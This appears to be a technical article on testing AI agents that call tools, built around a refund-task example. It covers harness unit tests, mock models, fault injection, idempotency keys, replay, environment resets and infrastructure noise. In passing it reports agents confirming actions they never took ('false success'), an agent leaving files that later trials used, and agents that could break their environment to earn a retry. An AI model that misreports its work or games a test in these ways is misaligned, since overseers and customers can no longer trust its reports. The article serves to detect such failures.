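# Testing AI agents that use tools: deterministic checks, property assertions and outcome verification

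## What has to be tested when an AI agent uses tools?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool is ordinary software with a name and a fixed set of inputs, such as a function that looks up an order, edits a file or sends an email. Tools act on real records, so an agent's mistakes can directly cost money or destroy data, unlike those of a chatbot that only produces text. Tests therefore have to cover the software around the model, whether the agent follows the rules that apply to it, and the changes it makes.

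### The agent loop

The language model depends on other software to run its tools. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the developer's application (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model can describe sending an email without a tool, but it needs one to send the email.

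The harness is the software that manages this exchange. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's message together with instructions and a list of the available tools. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again with everything so far. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer and no tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

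Environment state is the stored data that an agent can read or change, such as database rows, files and sent messages. As Bolin points out, an agent's output includes more than its closing message, and for a coding agent the main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The model writes the closing message and the tools change the environment state, but nothing in the loop ensures that the message matches the state.

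### Trial, transcript, outcome and verifier

Most of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the complete record of that trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

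A verifier is the program that decides whether a trial passed. Anthropic calls it a "grader" and allows several per task, each scoring some part of the transcript or the outcome. A team can require all of them to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. Anthropic also stresses that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together, so anyone investigating a failed trial has to consider both.

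Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows why a verifier needs to check the outcome. A traveller asks a support agent to note a preference for a quiet hotel room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. Anyone who graded only the final reply would pass this run. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test system, starts every trial in a fresh environment with the same known records, so the team can trace any change in the records to that run.

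### Why one expected text is not enough

A common way to test a program is to run it on a chosen input and compare the output with a stored answer. For an agent, this comparison rejects good work, because most tasks can be done correctly in many ways. Microsoft's example of a brittle test for the quiet-room task requires four tool calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the support ticket. An agent could open the ticket first, skip the profile, or repeat a read after a temporary network error, and still do the job. Anthropic reports the same problem in its own work, where agents regularly found valid approaches that the test designers had not foreseen. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, accepts any sequence of reads and writes, as well as extra clarifying questions, as long as the final requirements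 are met.

A test can define a correct result too narrowly. In a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found and used a loophole in the written policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution to be better for the customer.

The same agent also behaves differently from run to run on identical input. Models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. On ordinary servers, output still varies at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 distinct completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New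 York" and 8 as "New York City".

This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Other people's traffic can therefore alter an answer. The researchers made all 1,000 completions identical by using modified routines, but in a separate speed test their improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

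Such small differences grow in an agent because each choice is added to the conversation that produces the next one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that repeated runs on programming tasks often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and go on to follow different solution strategies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models, all of them now old, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Across the 1,140 runs, the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even where the sequence of tools was identical. The tool sequences were fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments passed to the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69, but this variation was not significantly related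 to success.

Yagubyan concludes that tests should examine tool calls and not prose. This is sound, but a test that stores only one sequence of calls will fail a run that reaches the right result through different calls. This would be a problem even if models always gave the same run for the same input, because a customer who worded the request differently would set off another run, which might be equally correct.

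### The refund example

A small task is enough to show what can replace the stored answer. A customer of an online shop asks for a refund of order 1042, which cost $60. The same customer also has order 1043, for $85, and has asked for nothing to happen to it. The agent has tools for looking up orders, requesting approval from a supervisor, issuing refunds and sending email. The shop's policy contains four rules:

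- Look up an order before refunding it.
- Get approval if the refunds under one customer request exceed $100.
- Send one confirmation email.
- Use at most 12 tool calls.

The shortest correct run needs three calls. The model requests a lookup of order 1042, and the harness returns the order with its price. The model requests a refund of $60, and the refund tool adds a row to the refunds table and changes the order's status. The model requests a confirmation email and, once the harness reports that the email has gone out, writes a closing message to the customer. A correct run leaves these records:

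| Record | Before the trial | After a correct trial |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | none | one row: order 1042, $60 |
| Order 1042 | delivered | refunded |
| Sent emails | none | one confirmation |
| Order 1043 | delivered | delivered |

Other runs are just as good. The agent may list both of the customer's orders first, or read order 1042 again after the refund to confirm it, and the final records will be the same. The approval rule doesn't apply to a correct run, since $60 is under the limit, but it would apply if the agent refunded both orders, for a total of $145, or refunded order 1042 twice, for $120.

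*τ-bench* (2024), an early set of agent tests, simulates a shop whose orders are stored in a database that the agent can reach only through tools. It gives the agent a written policy and computes the score from the final database and the agent's messages to the user. A sample refund test in Anthropic's guide requires a processed refund and a resolved ticket in the records, a refund call for at most $100 in the transcript, and no more than ten turns of conversation.

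### Three kinds of check

Suppose the payment service issues the refund, but its reply gets lost and the harness receives only a timeout. If the harness automatically resends calls that time out, the customer gets a second refund, for a total of $120. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this failure in a sandbox of six simulated services. In faulted runs, every required action happened exactly once 72% of the time without automatic retries by the software beneath the model, but only 50% of the time with them, because the retries created duplicates before the model received any sign of trouble.

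A developer can find this bug without a model. A **software test** replaces the model with a script that requests one refund, and the payment service with a fake that records the refund but withholds its reply. The test then checks that the refunds table holds exactly one row. It gives the same result every time, and it can trigger on demand a fault that might not occur in a hundred ordinary trials. It cannot test the model's judgement, because the script has replaced the model. A July 2026 article by the software company Red Hat describes an agent that passes all its unit tests but, in production, runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello".

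A duplicate refund can also come from the model's own decision. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of agent tests, the first attempt to submit a refund returns a status such as "pending", with a note that the result is unconfirmed. The refund has gone through in one version of the task but not in the other, and the agent can find out by reading the refunds on the order. An agent that resubmits without checking will sometimes pay the customer twice, even though the harness did what the model requested.

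A **property** catches this. It is a rule that must hold in every trial, whatever route the agent takes, such as "no order receives more than one refund". To check this rule, a program reads the run's events and counts the refunds that the payment service carried out for each order. The check needs no stored answer, so the same few lines of code work for every refund task in the suite.

Property assertions should also cover rules about the order of events. Looking up an order does not change the database, so only the transcript shows whether the agent did it before paying the refund. The advice to ignore the agent's route therefore does not apply to these rules. One test in *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) rejects a run in which the agent describes a product correctly but first runs a catalogue search that the workflow does not permit. Gupta leaves it to the workflow's owner to decide whether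 such a search is acceptable. In the refund example, the owner requires the lookup but has said nothing about listing the other orders, so a tester should enforce the lookup and allow the listing.

Suppose an agent looks up order 1042, sends one email confirming the refund, and stops. It made two tool calls, looked up the order before acting, spent nothing that needs approval, and obeyed all four rules of the policy, but the customer was never refunded. A **state check** compares the records at the end of the run with the records the task calls for. This run fails the check because the refunds table is empty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies this kind of failure, which is called false success.

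In practice, agents often obey prohibitions without completing the task. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested sixteen models on 555 customer-management tasks at the software company Salesforce. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In one run, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The checks on its reply, on the required actions and on their order all passed. Only the state check failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

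State checks can also miss errors. An agent might refund order 1042 twice, notice, and reverse one of the payments. A verifier that compares only final balances would pass the run, so Li counts every execution of an action, including those the agent later undid.

| What goes wrong | Software test | Property | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness resends the refund after a timeout | caught | caught only if a timeout occurs in the trial | caught only if a timeout occurs in the trial |
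| The agent issues a second refund for order 1042 | missed | caught | caught |
| The agent confirms a refund that it never made | missed | missed | caught |
| The agent refunds order 1042 without looking it up | missed | caught | missed |
| The agent refunds twice and reverses one payment | missed | caught | missed if it compares only balances |
| The agent promises the money by tonight, with no basis | missed | missed | missed |

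Anthropic compares a set of evaluation methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Gupta tested three kinds of check on recorded runs, using 30 planted faults that were each designed to be detectable by only one kind. Each kind found 10 faults and together they found all 30, but this result follows from the design. The duplicated purchase at Salesforce is better evidence for combining methods, since it arose in an actual run and three of the four checks missed it. How much a further check adds depends on whether it uses different evidence, and two programs that read the same transcript may well miss the same faults.

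Catching the unfounded promise in the last row of the table requires judging what a sentence means. Microsoft gives this job to a second language model and asks it a narrow question. In the quiet-room task, the second model decides only whether the reply warned the traveller that the room is subject to availability, and ordinary code checks the booking and the ticket. Just 30 of the 507 tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* need this kind of judgement.

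## How do you test the parts that should behave the same every time?

The harness around a model is ordinary software. It checks the arguments of tool calls, logs in to services, resends failed requests and stops an agent that runs for too long, and it should do all of this the same way every time. Developers can therefore test it without a real model, in milliseconds and at almost no cost.

### What belongs in these tests

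In *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, the payments company Block describes how it tests its open-source agent, Goose. The unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, cover retries, turn limits, tool schemas, extensions and delegation to subagents. A tool schema formally describes the inputs that a tool accepts, such as a whole number for the order and a positive amount for the refund. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a task. *The Agent Testing Pyramid* (rchaves, 2025) adds authentication, rate limits and the storage of an agent's memory to the list of things to unit test.

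For the refund task, such tests might look like this:

| Part | What the test makes happen | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | The model requests a refund of "sixty" dollars | The model gets an error, and the payment service gets no request |
| Authentication | The payment service rejects an expired login | The harness renews the login and issues one refund |
| Call limit | The model requests lookups without end | The harness stops after 12 tool calls |
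| Error handling | The order database is down | The model gets an error marked as temporary |
| Delegation | The main agent gives the lookup to a subagent | The order details reach the main agent |

The tools need their own tests. *Evals for WebMCP* (Kulikowski, 2026), a guide for websites that offer tools to agents, recommends ordinary tests of a tool's logic, return values and effects on the page. Error messages also have to let the model distinguish temporary faults, which are worth a retry, from permanent ones. In Kulikowski's example, a customer orders a pizza with a discount code, the discount tool fails, and the agent then charges the full price. A developer can make the earlier calls by hand to bring the order to the point of failure, then test the discount tool there without a model.

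### Replacing the model with a script

Goose reaches every model through a common interface called a provider. A test can supply a mock provider, which has the same functions as a real one but returns fixed replies. For the refund task, the test would run as follows:

1. The tester writes a list of replies: a request to look up order 1042, a request to refund $60, a request to send an email, and a closing message.
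2. The harness sends the customer's message to the mock, which ignores it and returns the first reply.
3. The harness checks the arguments, runs the lookup on a test database, adds the result to the conversation and calls the mock again.
4. The mock returns the next reply, and the cycle continues until the closing message.
5. The test checks which tools the harness ran, with which arguments, and what it passed back to the mock.

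If this test passes on one run and fails on the next, the fault is in the software, since the mock's replies never change.

A mock can also give replies that a real model rarely gives. One of Block's mocks returns an error on every call, and another returns plain text where the harness might expect a tool call. Alloy, a library for building agents, lets a script include long delays or an error that arrives after part of the model's reasoning has come through. The test can then check that a retry does not send the same reasoning again.

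### Making the tools fail

Deliberately causing failures in this way is called fault injection, and it works on tools as well as models. A fake tool needs a rule for the retry as well as the first call. In the test suite of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), half of the retries after a timeout succeed, but a permission error comes back every time. A good harness would retry after the timeout and give up after the permission error. To make the test repeatable, the developer should script the response to the retry rather than leave it to chance.

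Timeouts need two tests, because the request may never have reached the service, or the service may have carried it out and the reply got lost. Li's sandbox returns an identical response in both cases, so the error doesn't show which one happened. A harness that never retries will pass the lost-reply test, but it will leave customers without their refunds when the request never reached the service.

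Here is the lost-reply test for the refund task in simplified Python. It leaves out the lookup and the email because only the refund call matters here.

```python
def test_lost_reply_leaves_one_refund():
    payments = FakePayments()
    payments.lose_reply_to(call=1)   # record the refund, then time out
    model = MockModel([
        tool_call("refund", order=1042, amount=60),
        message("Your refund is on its way."),
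    ])
    run_agent(model, payments, max_retries=2)
    assert payments.refunds == [(1042, 60)]
```

After the timeout, the harness resends the request and passes the second reply, a confirmation, to the model. The model made one refund call and received one confirmation, but the refunds list has two rows, so the test fails.

### Fixing the duplicate refund

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the key together with the result. If a request arrives with a key that the service has already seen, it returns the stored result and does nothing else. The harness needs only a small change:

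```python
key = new_key()                      # once for each tool call
for attempt in range(max_retries + 1):
    try:
        return payments.refund(order, amount, key)
    except Timeout:
        continue
raise OutcomeUnknown(order, amount)
```

Now the second request carries the same key as the first, the service returns the original confirmation, and the test finds one row. The key has to be created outside the loop, because a new key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new refund. In 432 cases in Li's experiments, the agent reused the original key on a retry and caused no duplicates. In two other cases, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and caused a duplicate each time. Another test should refund two different customers and expect two rows, to catch a harness that uses one key for everything.

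If the harness reads the refunds table before resending a request, it will catch a refund that has already gone through, but it will miss a timed-out request that is still waiting in a queue. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose the request has vanished in one case and will go through in an hour in another. During that hour, every check returns the same result in both cases. A harness that resends in the first case, as it must to complete the task, will also resend in the second and pay the customer twice.

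When the original request was still on its way, the six frontier models in the study duplicated the action in 56% of runs, usually after checking for it and finding nothing. Across all the faults that Li tested on four models, offering a key on every write cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Some operations don't need a key because they are naturally idempotent, which means that repeating the call has no further effect. The refund tool in Li's sandbox is one example.

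A key prevents a second payment, but it does not show whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied what happens when the harness crashes at this point. Xu replayed 96 prerecorded model responses under ten kinds of fault and used a separate record at the target service to check what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system repeated no actions, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. In another test, Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the restarted harness queries the service to find out which actions took effect. The system still repeated no actions, but the outcomes of all 100 actions that had taken effect before a crash remained unknown.

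The refund suite should therefore include a crash after the payment, and check that the restarted harness finds the refund and marks it complete. This protection slows the system down. Xu's full system handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

### Recording real sessions

A handwritten fake contains only the behaviour its author thought of, so Block also records real sessions and plays them back. Goose connects to many of its tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In record mode, the test runs the real server and saves everything that passes in and out of it, including error output. In playback mode, the saved session replaces the server. The tests check the sequence of tool calls and the flow of the interaction, but not the exact text of the outputs. Under Goose's testing guide,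 developers store these recordings alongside the other test files.

Block also records and replays the model's responses. A wrapper around the real provider saves each request and response in a file, under a hash of the input messages. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text gives a different code. During playback, the wrapper hashes each new request in the same way and returns the response saved under that hash. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a similar system for Docker's own agents. That system saves the exchanges in a "cassette" file.

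What goes into the hash determines which changes the test detects. Block's interface passes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool definitions separately from the messages. If the hash covers only the messages, a developer could rewrite the description of the refund tool and still get the old reply. ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), hashes the whole request, including the system message, the model's name and the tool definitions. Changing any of these requires a new recording, which means more work but fewer outdated tests.

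A request's content may not be enough to identify the right saved response. If an agent looks up order 1042 before and after a refund, it makes the same call twice, but the order's status changes from "delivered" to "refunded". *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks a request's position in the run as well as its content before returning a saved response.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a test also needs a rule for requests that match nothing in the recording. ActiveGraph's permissive mode calls the real model whenever a request has changed, while its strict mode stops at the first difference. Strict mode is better for regression tests because a live call would bring back the variation that the recording was meant to remove.

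Recordings go out of date in two ways. If the harness starts sending different requests, a strict test fails and the developer knows to record again. If the payment company changes its service, or the model provider releases a better model, the requests still match and the test keeps passing with old answers. The test can't detect this, so teams need to re-record at regular intervals.

Recording too much also makes a test useless. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turned six recorded incidents into tests. In one, an agent's refund tool used the order number as the refund amount, so order 1042 would get a refund of $1,042. The fix was a cap inside the tool. A test that replayed everything, including the tool's old output, failed both the faulty and the fixed code because the tool never ran. Their system, also called Chronicle, instead replays the model's request and runs the new version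 of the tool. This gave the right verdict on all six incidents.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools to see which ones the tests would catch. Full replay caught none, and Chronicle caught 51. No test based on these recordings could have caught another 110, because those changes either were in code that the recorded input never reached or didn't affect the decision on that input. The remaining 31 altered only details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. The incidents were few and simple and used simulated models, but they support replaying the model in refund tests while running the refund tool live against a test database.

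### Checking the fake against the real service

The duplicate-refund test passes only because the fake payment service handles keys correctly. If the real service ignores them, customers will still get two refunds. A conformance test checks for such differences by sending the same requests to both services and comparing the results.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, give a precise definition of what the fake has to match. They treat a service as a function *f* that takes a request *r* and the current state *S*, and produces a new state and an output. A replica *g* is equivalent to the real service if

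*f*(*r*, *S*) = *g*(*r*, *S*)

for every state *S* and every request *r* that the test tasks use. Agent-Diff doesn't need to copy all of Slack or Google Calendar, only the operations that its tasks require. For the refund task, this means looking up orders, requesting approval, issuing refunds and sending email.

The tests in Agent-Diff check less than this definition requires. Pysklo and colleagues sent identical requests to the real services and to their replicas, then compared the structure of the responses (field names, data types, page format and error codes). A replica that returned the wrong amount in the right field would pass. They also had a language model try invalid and extreme inputs on the real services to find undocumented errors, which they then copied into the replicas.

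The definition leaves out timing, because it assumes that *f* always produces an output, and a lost reply is no output. A team that relies on idempotency keys should therefore test them directly. It can send the same refund request twice with the same key, both to the payment company's test system and to the fake, and count the refunds in each. It should also reuse the key with a different amount. Li's billing service rejects such requests, following the payment company Stripe.

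Some simulated services have no real counterpart. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, used language models to write whole environments for training agents, and a pair of agents to check them. The testing agent has access to the tools and the current state but not the code, and makes both valid calls and invalid ones, such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. After the environment runs each call, the checking agent reads the tool's code, the result and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 rounds, Song and colleagues discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85% of its checks, which left 191.

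That threshold may be acceptable for training, but a refund tool that mishandled 15 calls in 100 would be useless in a test. The checking agent can also make mistakes, and it has no real service to compare with. In testing, this method is more useful for finding bugs. A developer can confirm each failed call and turn it into an ordinary test with a fixed answer.

### What should run on every code change?

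Block divides its tests into four layers, according to how much uncertainty it accepts in each:

| Layer | What it tests | How Block judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic foundations | The harness, with mock models | Pass or fail |
| Reproducible reality | Tool use and long conversations, with recordings | The sequence of tool calls |
| Probabilistic performance | The real agent on benchmark tasks, several times each | Whether the success rate has dropped |
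| Vibes and judgment | Summaries, research and creative work | A language model scores each result three times, and the majority counts |

Many software teams run a set of tests automatically on every proposed code change, a practice called continuous integration. Block includes its mocks and recordings in this set but leaves out live models, which it considers too expensive, slow and unreliable. Its developers run the benchmarks when they need them.

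The main argument for this choice is that a failed test should point to a fault in the new code. If a suite has 20 independent live tests and each passes 95% of the time, a harmless change will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Developers soon learn to ignore such failures. The argument against it is that a new prompt or model can make the agent much worse without failing any test that uses mocks or recordings. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, advises letting every layer of tests block a release, including a final layer that runs the new version on copies of real traffic.

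The two positions are compatible, because a team can release less often than it changes its code. It can run the repeatable tests on every change, and the live tests before each release and after any change to the model, the prompt or the tool descriptions.

Goose makes some live calls on proposed changes. *ci: enable agentic provider live tests* (codefromthecrypt, 2026) set up a check in which three coding agents must each read a file and return a known string from it. This tests the login and the connection, but barely measures how well the agents work. Even such small checks need upkeep. Goose (2026) added a setting to skip chosen providers, and an automated reviewer pointed out that the script would print "All tests passed!" even if it had skipped every provider.

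### The model's choices

If a mock model's script mistakenly requests a refund of order 1043, a correct harness will issue the refund and the tests in this section will pass.

These tests also miss a model's mistakes with idempotency keys if the harness relies on the model to supply them. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key for a retry and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the same family chose correctly all 40 times. A scripted model would have reused the valid key under either label, so only trials with the real model could reveal the problem.

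## How do you know a failure was the agent's and not the test environment's?

In trials with a real model, an agent can fail a task it is able to do because the database lacks the right records, a service doesn't respond, or there isn't enough memory or time. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a trial in which a robot agent's vision service went offline. The agent correctly reported that vision was down, but the test graded this as a failure. Another run in the same project counted 30 trials as failures because the connection to the model had broken.

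A faulty environment can also let an agent pass without completing the task. If the refunds table still holds a row for order 1042 from an earlier trial, an agent that only sends the confirmation email will leave the records the verifier checks for.

A few automatic checks rule out most of these errors. One uses a reference solution, which is a known correct way of doing the task.

| When | Check | In the refund task |
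|---|---|---|
| Before a batch of trials | The reference solution passes | A script that looks up order 1042, refunds $60 and sends the email gets a pass |
| Before a batch of trials | Software versions match the recorded ones | The database, the tools and the harness are the same as in the last batch |
| Before each trial | The starting state is identical | No refunds, no sent emails, both orders "delivered" |
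| Before each trial | The agent can reach the services it needs, and nothing else | Orders, approvals, payments and email respond, and an outside website doesn't |
| After each trial | No work is unfinished | The payment service has no pending refunds |
| After each trial | The environment stayed healthy | The logs show no outage, and no program ran out of memory |

The test requests to the services should only read data or come before the reset, so that they don't leave records of their own.

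### Resets and isolation

Every trial can start fresh, as in ThinkingBox, only if there is a way to reset the environment. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for running agent tests, requires every environment to provide a reset function. Without one, a task could inherit hidden changes from the task before it, and its result would depend on the order in which the tasks ran.

A reset must restore whatever the agent can change. For the refund task, reloading the orders, refunds, approvals and emails is enough. An agent with command-line access can also install packages, change settings and leave programs running. *SWE-Residual* (2026) therefore saves the whole machine for such tasks, including its running programs, and starts every trial from a separate copy. Before using a saved machine, the researchers confirm that the harness can connect to it, an agent can run commands on it, and the verifier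 works there.

If a batch of tests is interrupted and the environment changes before it resumes, the results can come from two different environments. *AGIBenchmark* restarts an interrupted trial from the beginning and allows the batch to resume only if the code, dependencies and environment match those recorded at the start.

Trials also have to be isolated from each other and from the answers. For *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents' memory, the researchers planted a marker file outside the agent's container (a closed-off software environment with its own files). They confirmed that the agent could not read the file or see the reference solutions from inside the container. If this isolation is unavailable, the run stops. The researchers adopted these rules after an audit invalidated their first run, which had no such isolation.

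### Changes that arrive late

A reset can fail to isolate trials even when it restores every record correctly. Suppose the payment service accepts the $60 refund at once but adds the row to the refunds table a minute later. The agent finishes, the verifier finds an empty table, and the trial fails. The harness then resets the database and starts the next trial, during which the late row appears. If the second agent also issues a refund, the verifier will count two and reject a correct run.

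Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, distinguish the two problems. A result is final only if nothing still in progress can change it, and two trials are separate only if one cannot affect the other. They tested both conditions by replaying fixed tool calls, without a model, against a service that applied each change 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds after accepting it. They ran 200 trials or pairs of trials for each scoring or isolation method, divided equally among the four delays.

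The harness recorded 50 successes out of 200, all at zero delay, when it scored as soon as the calls ended, and 200 out of 200 when it waited for each change to finish. When two runs shared the service's data, the first changed the second's result in 150 of 200 pairs because its late change overwrote the starting value the second had written. This never happened when each run stored its data under a separate name, or when the harness waited for the first run's change to finish before resetting the data and checking it.

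The delays were chosen for the experiment, so these counts don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, but they show that separate storage and waiting solve different problems. Giving each refund trial its own database keeps leftover rows out of the next trial, but the verifier can still read the table before the refund appears. If the verifier waits for the refund, it gets the right result, but the refund's row is still there when the next trial starts if both trials share a database.

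A team also has to decide when the outcome must appear. "The refund appears when the agent stops" and "the refund appears within 24 hours" are different outcomes, and testing the second requires a longer wait or a simulated clock. If a refund is still pending at the deadline, the trial has no result yet. Casheekar and Tangirala propose keeping a list of every operation that may still be running, with an identifier that the harness can use to check its outcome.

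Material left over from one trial can affect later ones. Casheekar and Tangirala note that the UK's AI Security Institute reported an agent in one of its tests leaving instructions and files that agents in later trials found and used. Public documents often don't fully explain how a test handles such leftovers. Of the ten tests whose documents Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, eight had clear descriptions of what was reset or deliberately kept, but six had no account of what happens to unfinished work. Only three had clear evidence that their trials could be counted separately. Some of these tests may have safeguards that their public documents omit.

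### Deciding which failures count

Services can fail even when the setup is sound, so a harness needs a rule for handling the affected trials. *MANGO Arena* (2026), in which agents order stock for companies in a simulated supply chain, lacked one in its first round, when 22 of one model's 288 calls failed. The software treated each failed call as an invalid order, so the company ordered nothing, and the log recorded that the agent had broken a rule. The researchers now count failed calls separately from the agent's decisions.

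In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), one system, the builder, creates a customer-support agent from a company's rules. The benchmark assigns blame for failures in a fixed order. It first excludes trials with a fault in the harness, such as a verifier error or an outage at the model provider. It then checks whether the builder left out a rule that the agent needed, and blames the agent only if all the rules were present. The same order suits the refund task. If the $100 approval rule is missing from the agent's instructions, a refund without approval is the developer's mistake.

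The hardest cases are faults the agent may have caused. The robot project treats every trial with a connection error in its vision service as inconclusive, whether the agent passed or failed. This is fairer than repeating only the failures, which would let lucky passes stand. *InfraBench* (2026) cannot use that rule, because its agents repair networks and can cut their own connections. If the setup fails, it leaves the trial unscored and repeats it, but once the agent has started, it scores everything. Otherwise, an agent could earn another attempt by breaking its environment. If the damage stops the verifier from running, the agent gets zero.

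A refund agent cannot switch off the payment service, but it could send so many lookups that the order database starts to reject them. The harness should therefore identify the cause from the services' own logs:

| What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The order database never started | Repeat the trial without a score |
| The payment service went down by itself during the trial | Inconclusive, repeat whatever the result |
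| The agent sent so many lookups that the database blocked it | Failure |
| The model used its whole output allowance without writing a reply | Failure, counted in its own category |
| The test deliberately withheld the payment service's reply | Score the trial as usual |

The missing reply comes from *MANGO Arena*, where seven calls each used exactly 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. A researcher comparing decisions may want to exclude such calls, but a shop should count them because its customer would get no refund. The last row matters because a harness that repeats every timeout would discard the trials in which a developer introduced the timeout as a test.

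*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reruns a trial only if the infrastructure caused the failure. Rerunning ordinary failures would count the best of several attempts as a single attempt. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would appear to succeed 94% of the time if the harness allowed it up to two more attempts after a failure (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936).

Excluding trials can distort a score too. If long trials are more likely to hit an outage, excluding the interrupted trials makes the remaining tasks easier on average. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* reports its results with and without the repeated attempts, so readers can see how much those attempts change the results.

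### How much memory is enough?

In February 2026, Anthropic measured how much computing resources alone can change an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old software or fitting a statistical model. According to *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company had noticed that its scores differed from those on the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

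The cause was the way Anthropic enforced each task's memory and processor limits. Container software has two settings, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves and a limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount that the task specified, so a container for a 2 GB task would be killed if its memory use rose above 2 GB even for a moment. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed such peaks.

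Anthropic then ran the same tasks with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts (1x) to no limit.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

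Extra resources up to 3x stopped containers from crashing but barely helped the agent, because most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. Beyond 3x, success rose by more than the fall in errors could explain, because agents could use memory-intensive methods. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

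The two settings should therefore differ, so that the gap between them absorbs short peaks while the upper limit keeps the task from becoming easier. Anthropic recommends choosing an upper limit at which scores differ from those at the guaranteed amount by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 3x limit achieved this and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Other tests need their own measurements. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores rose only 1.54 points at five times the original memory.

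Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers document and match their setups. Memory may not be the only cause of such differences. The company also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though it didn't measure this effect. A refund agent needs little memory, but it waits for the model and several services. A team comparing two versions of it should alternate their trials on the same machines, so that slow periods affect both.

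### Tasks that stop working

Even careful preparation doesn't keep a test sound for long. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, review by language models and attempts to cheat its tests before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks, found that 28 needed repair, and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

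The defects fell into three groups, and some tasks had more than one:

- **Instructions that disagreed with the verifier (16 tasks).** One verifier required the agent to leave a database file identical to the last byte, but the instructions never mentioned this.
- **Drift (12 tasks).** A software package, public service or web page that the task relied on had changed since release.
- **Environment problems (8 tasks).** The task allowed too little memory, processing power or time for a correct solution to run reliably.

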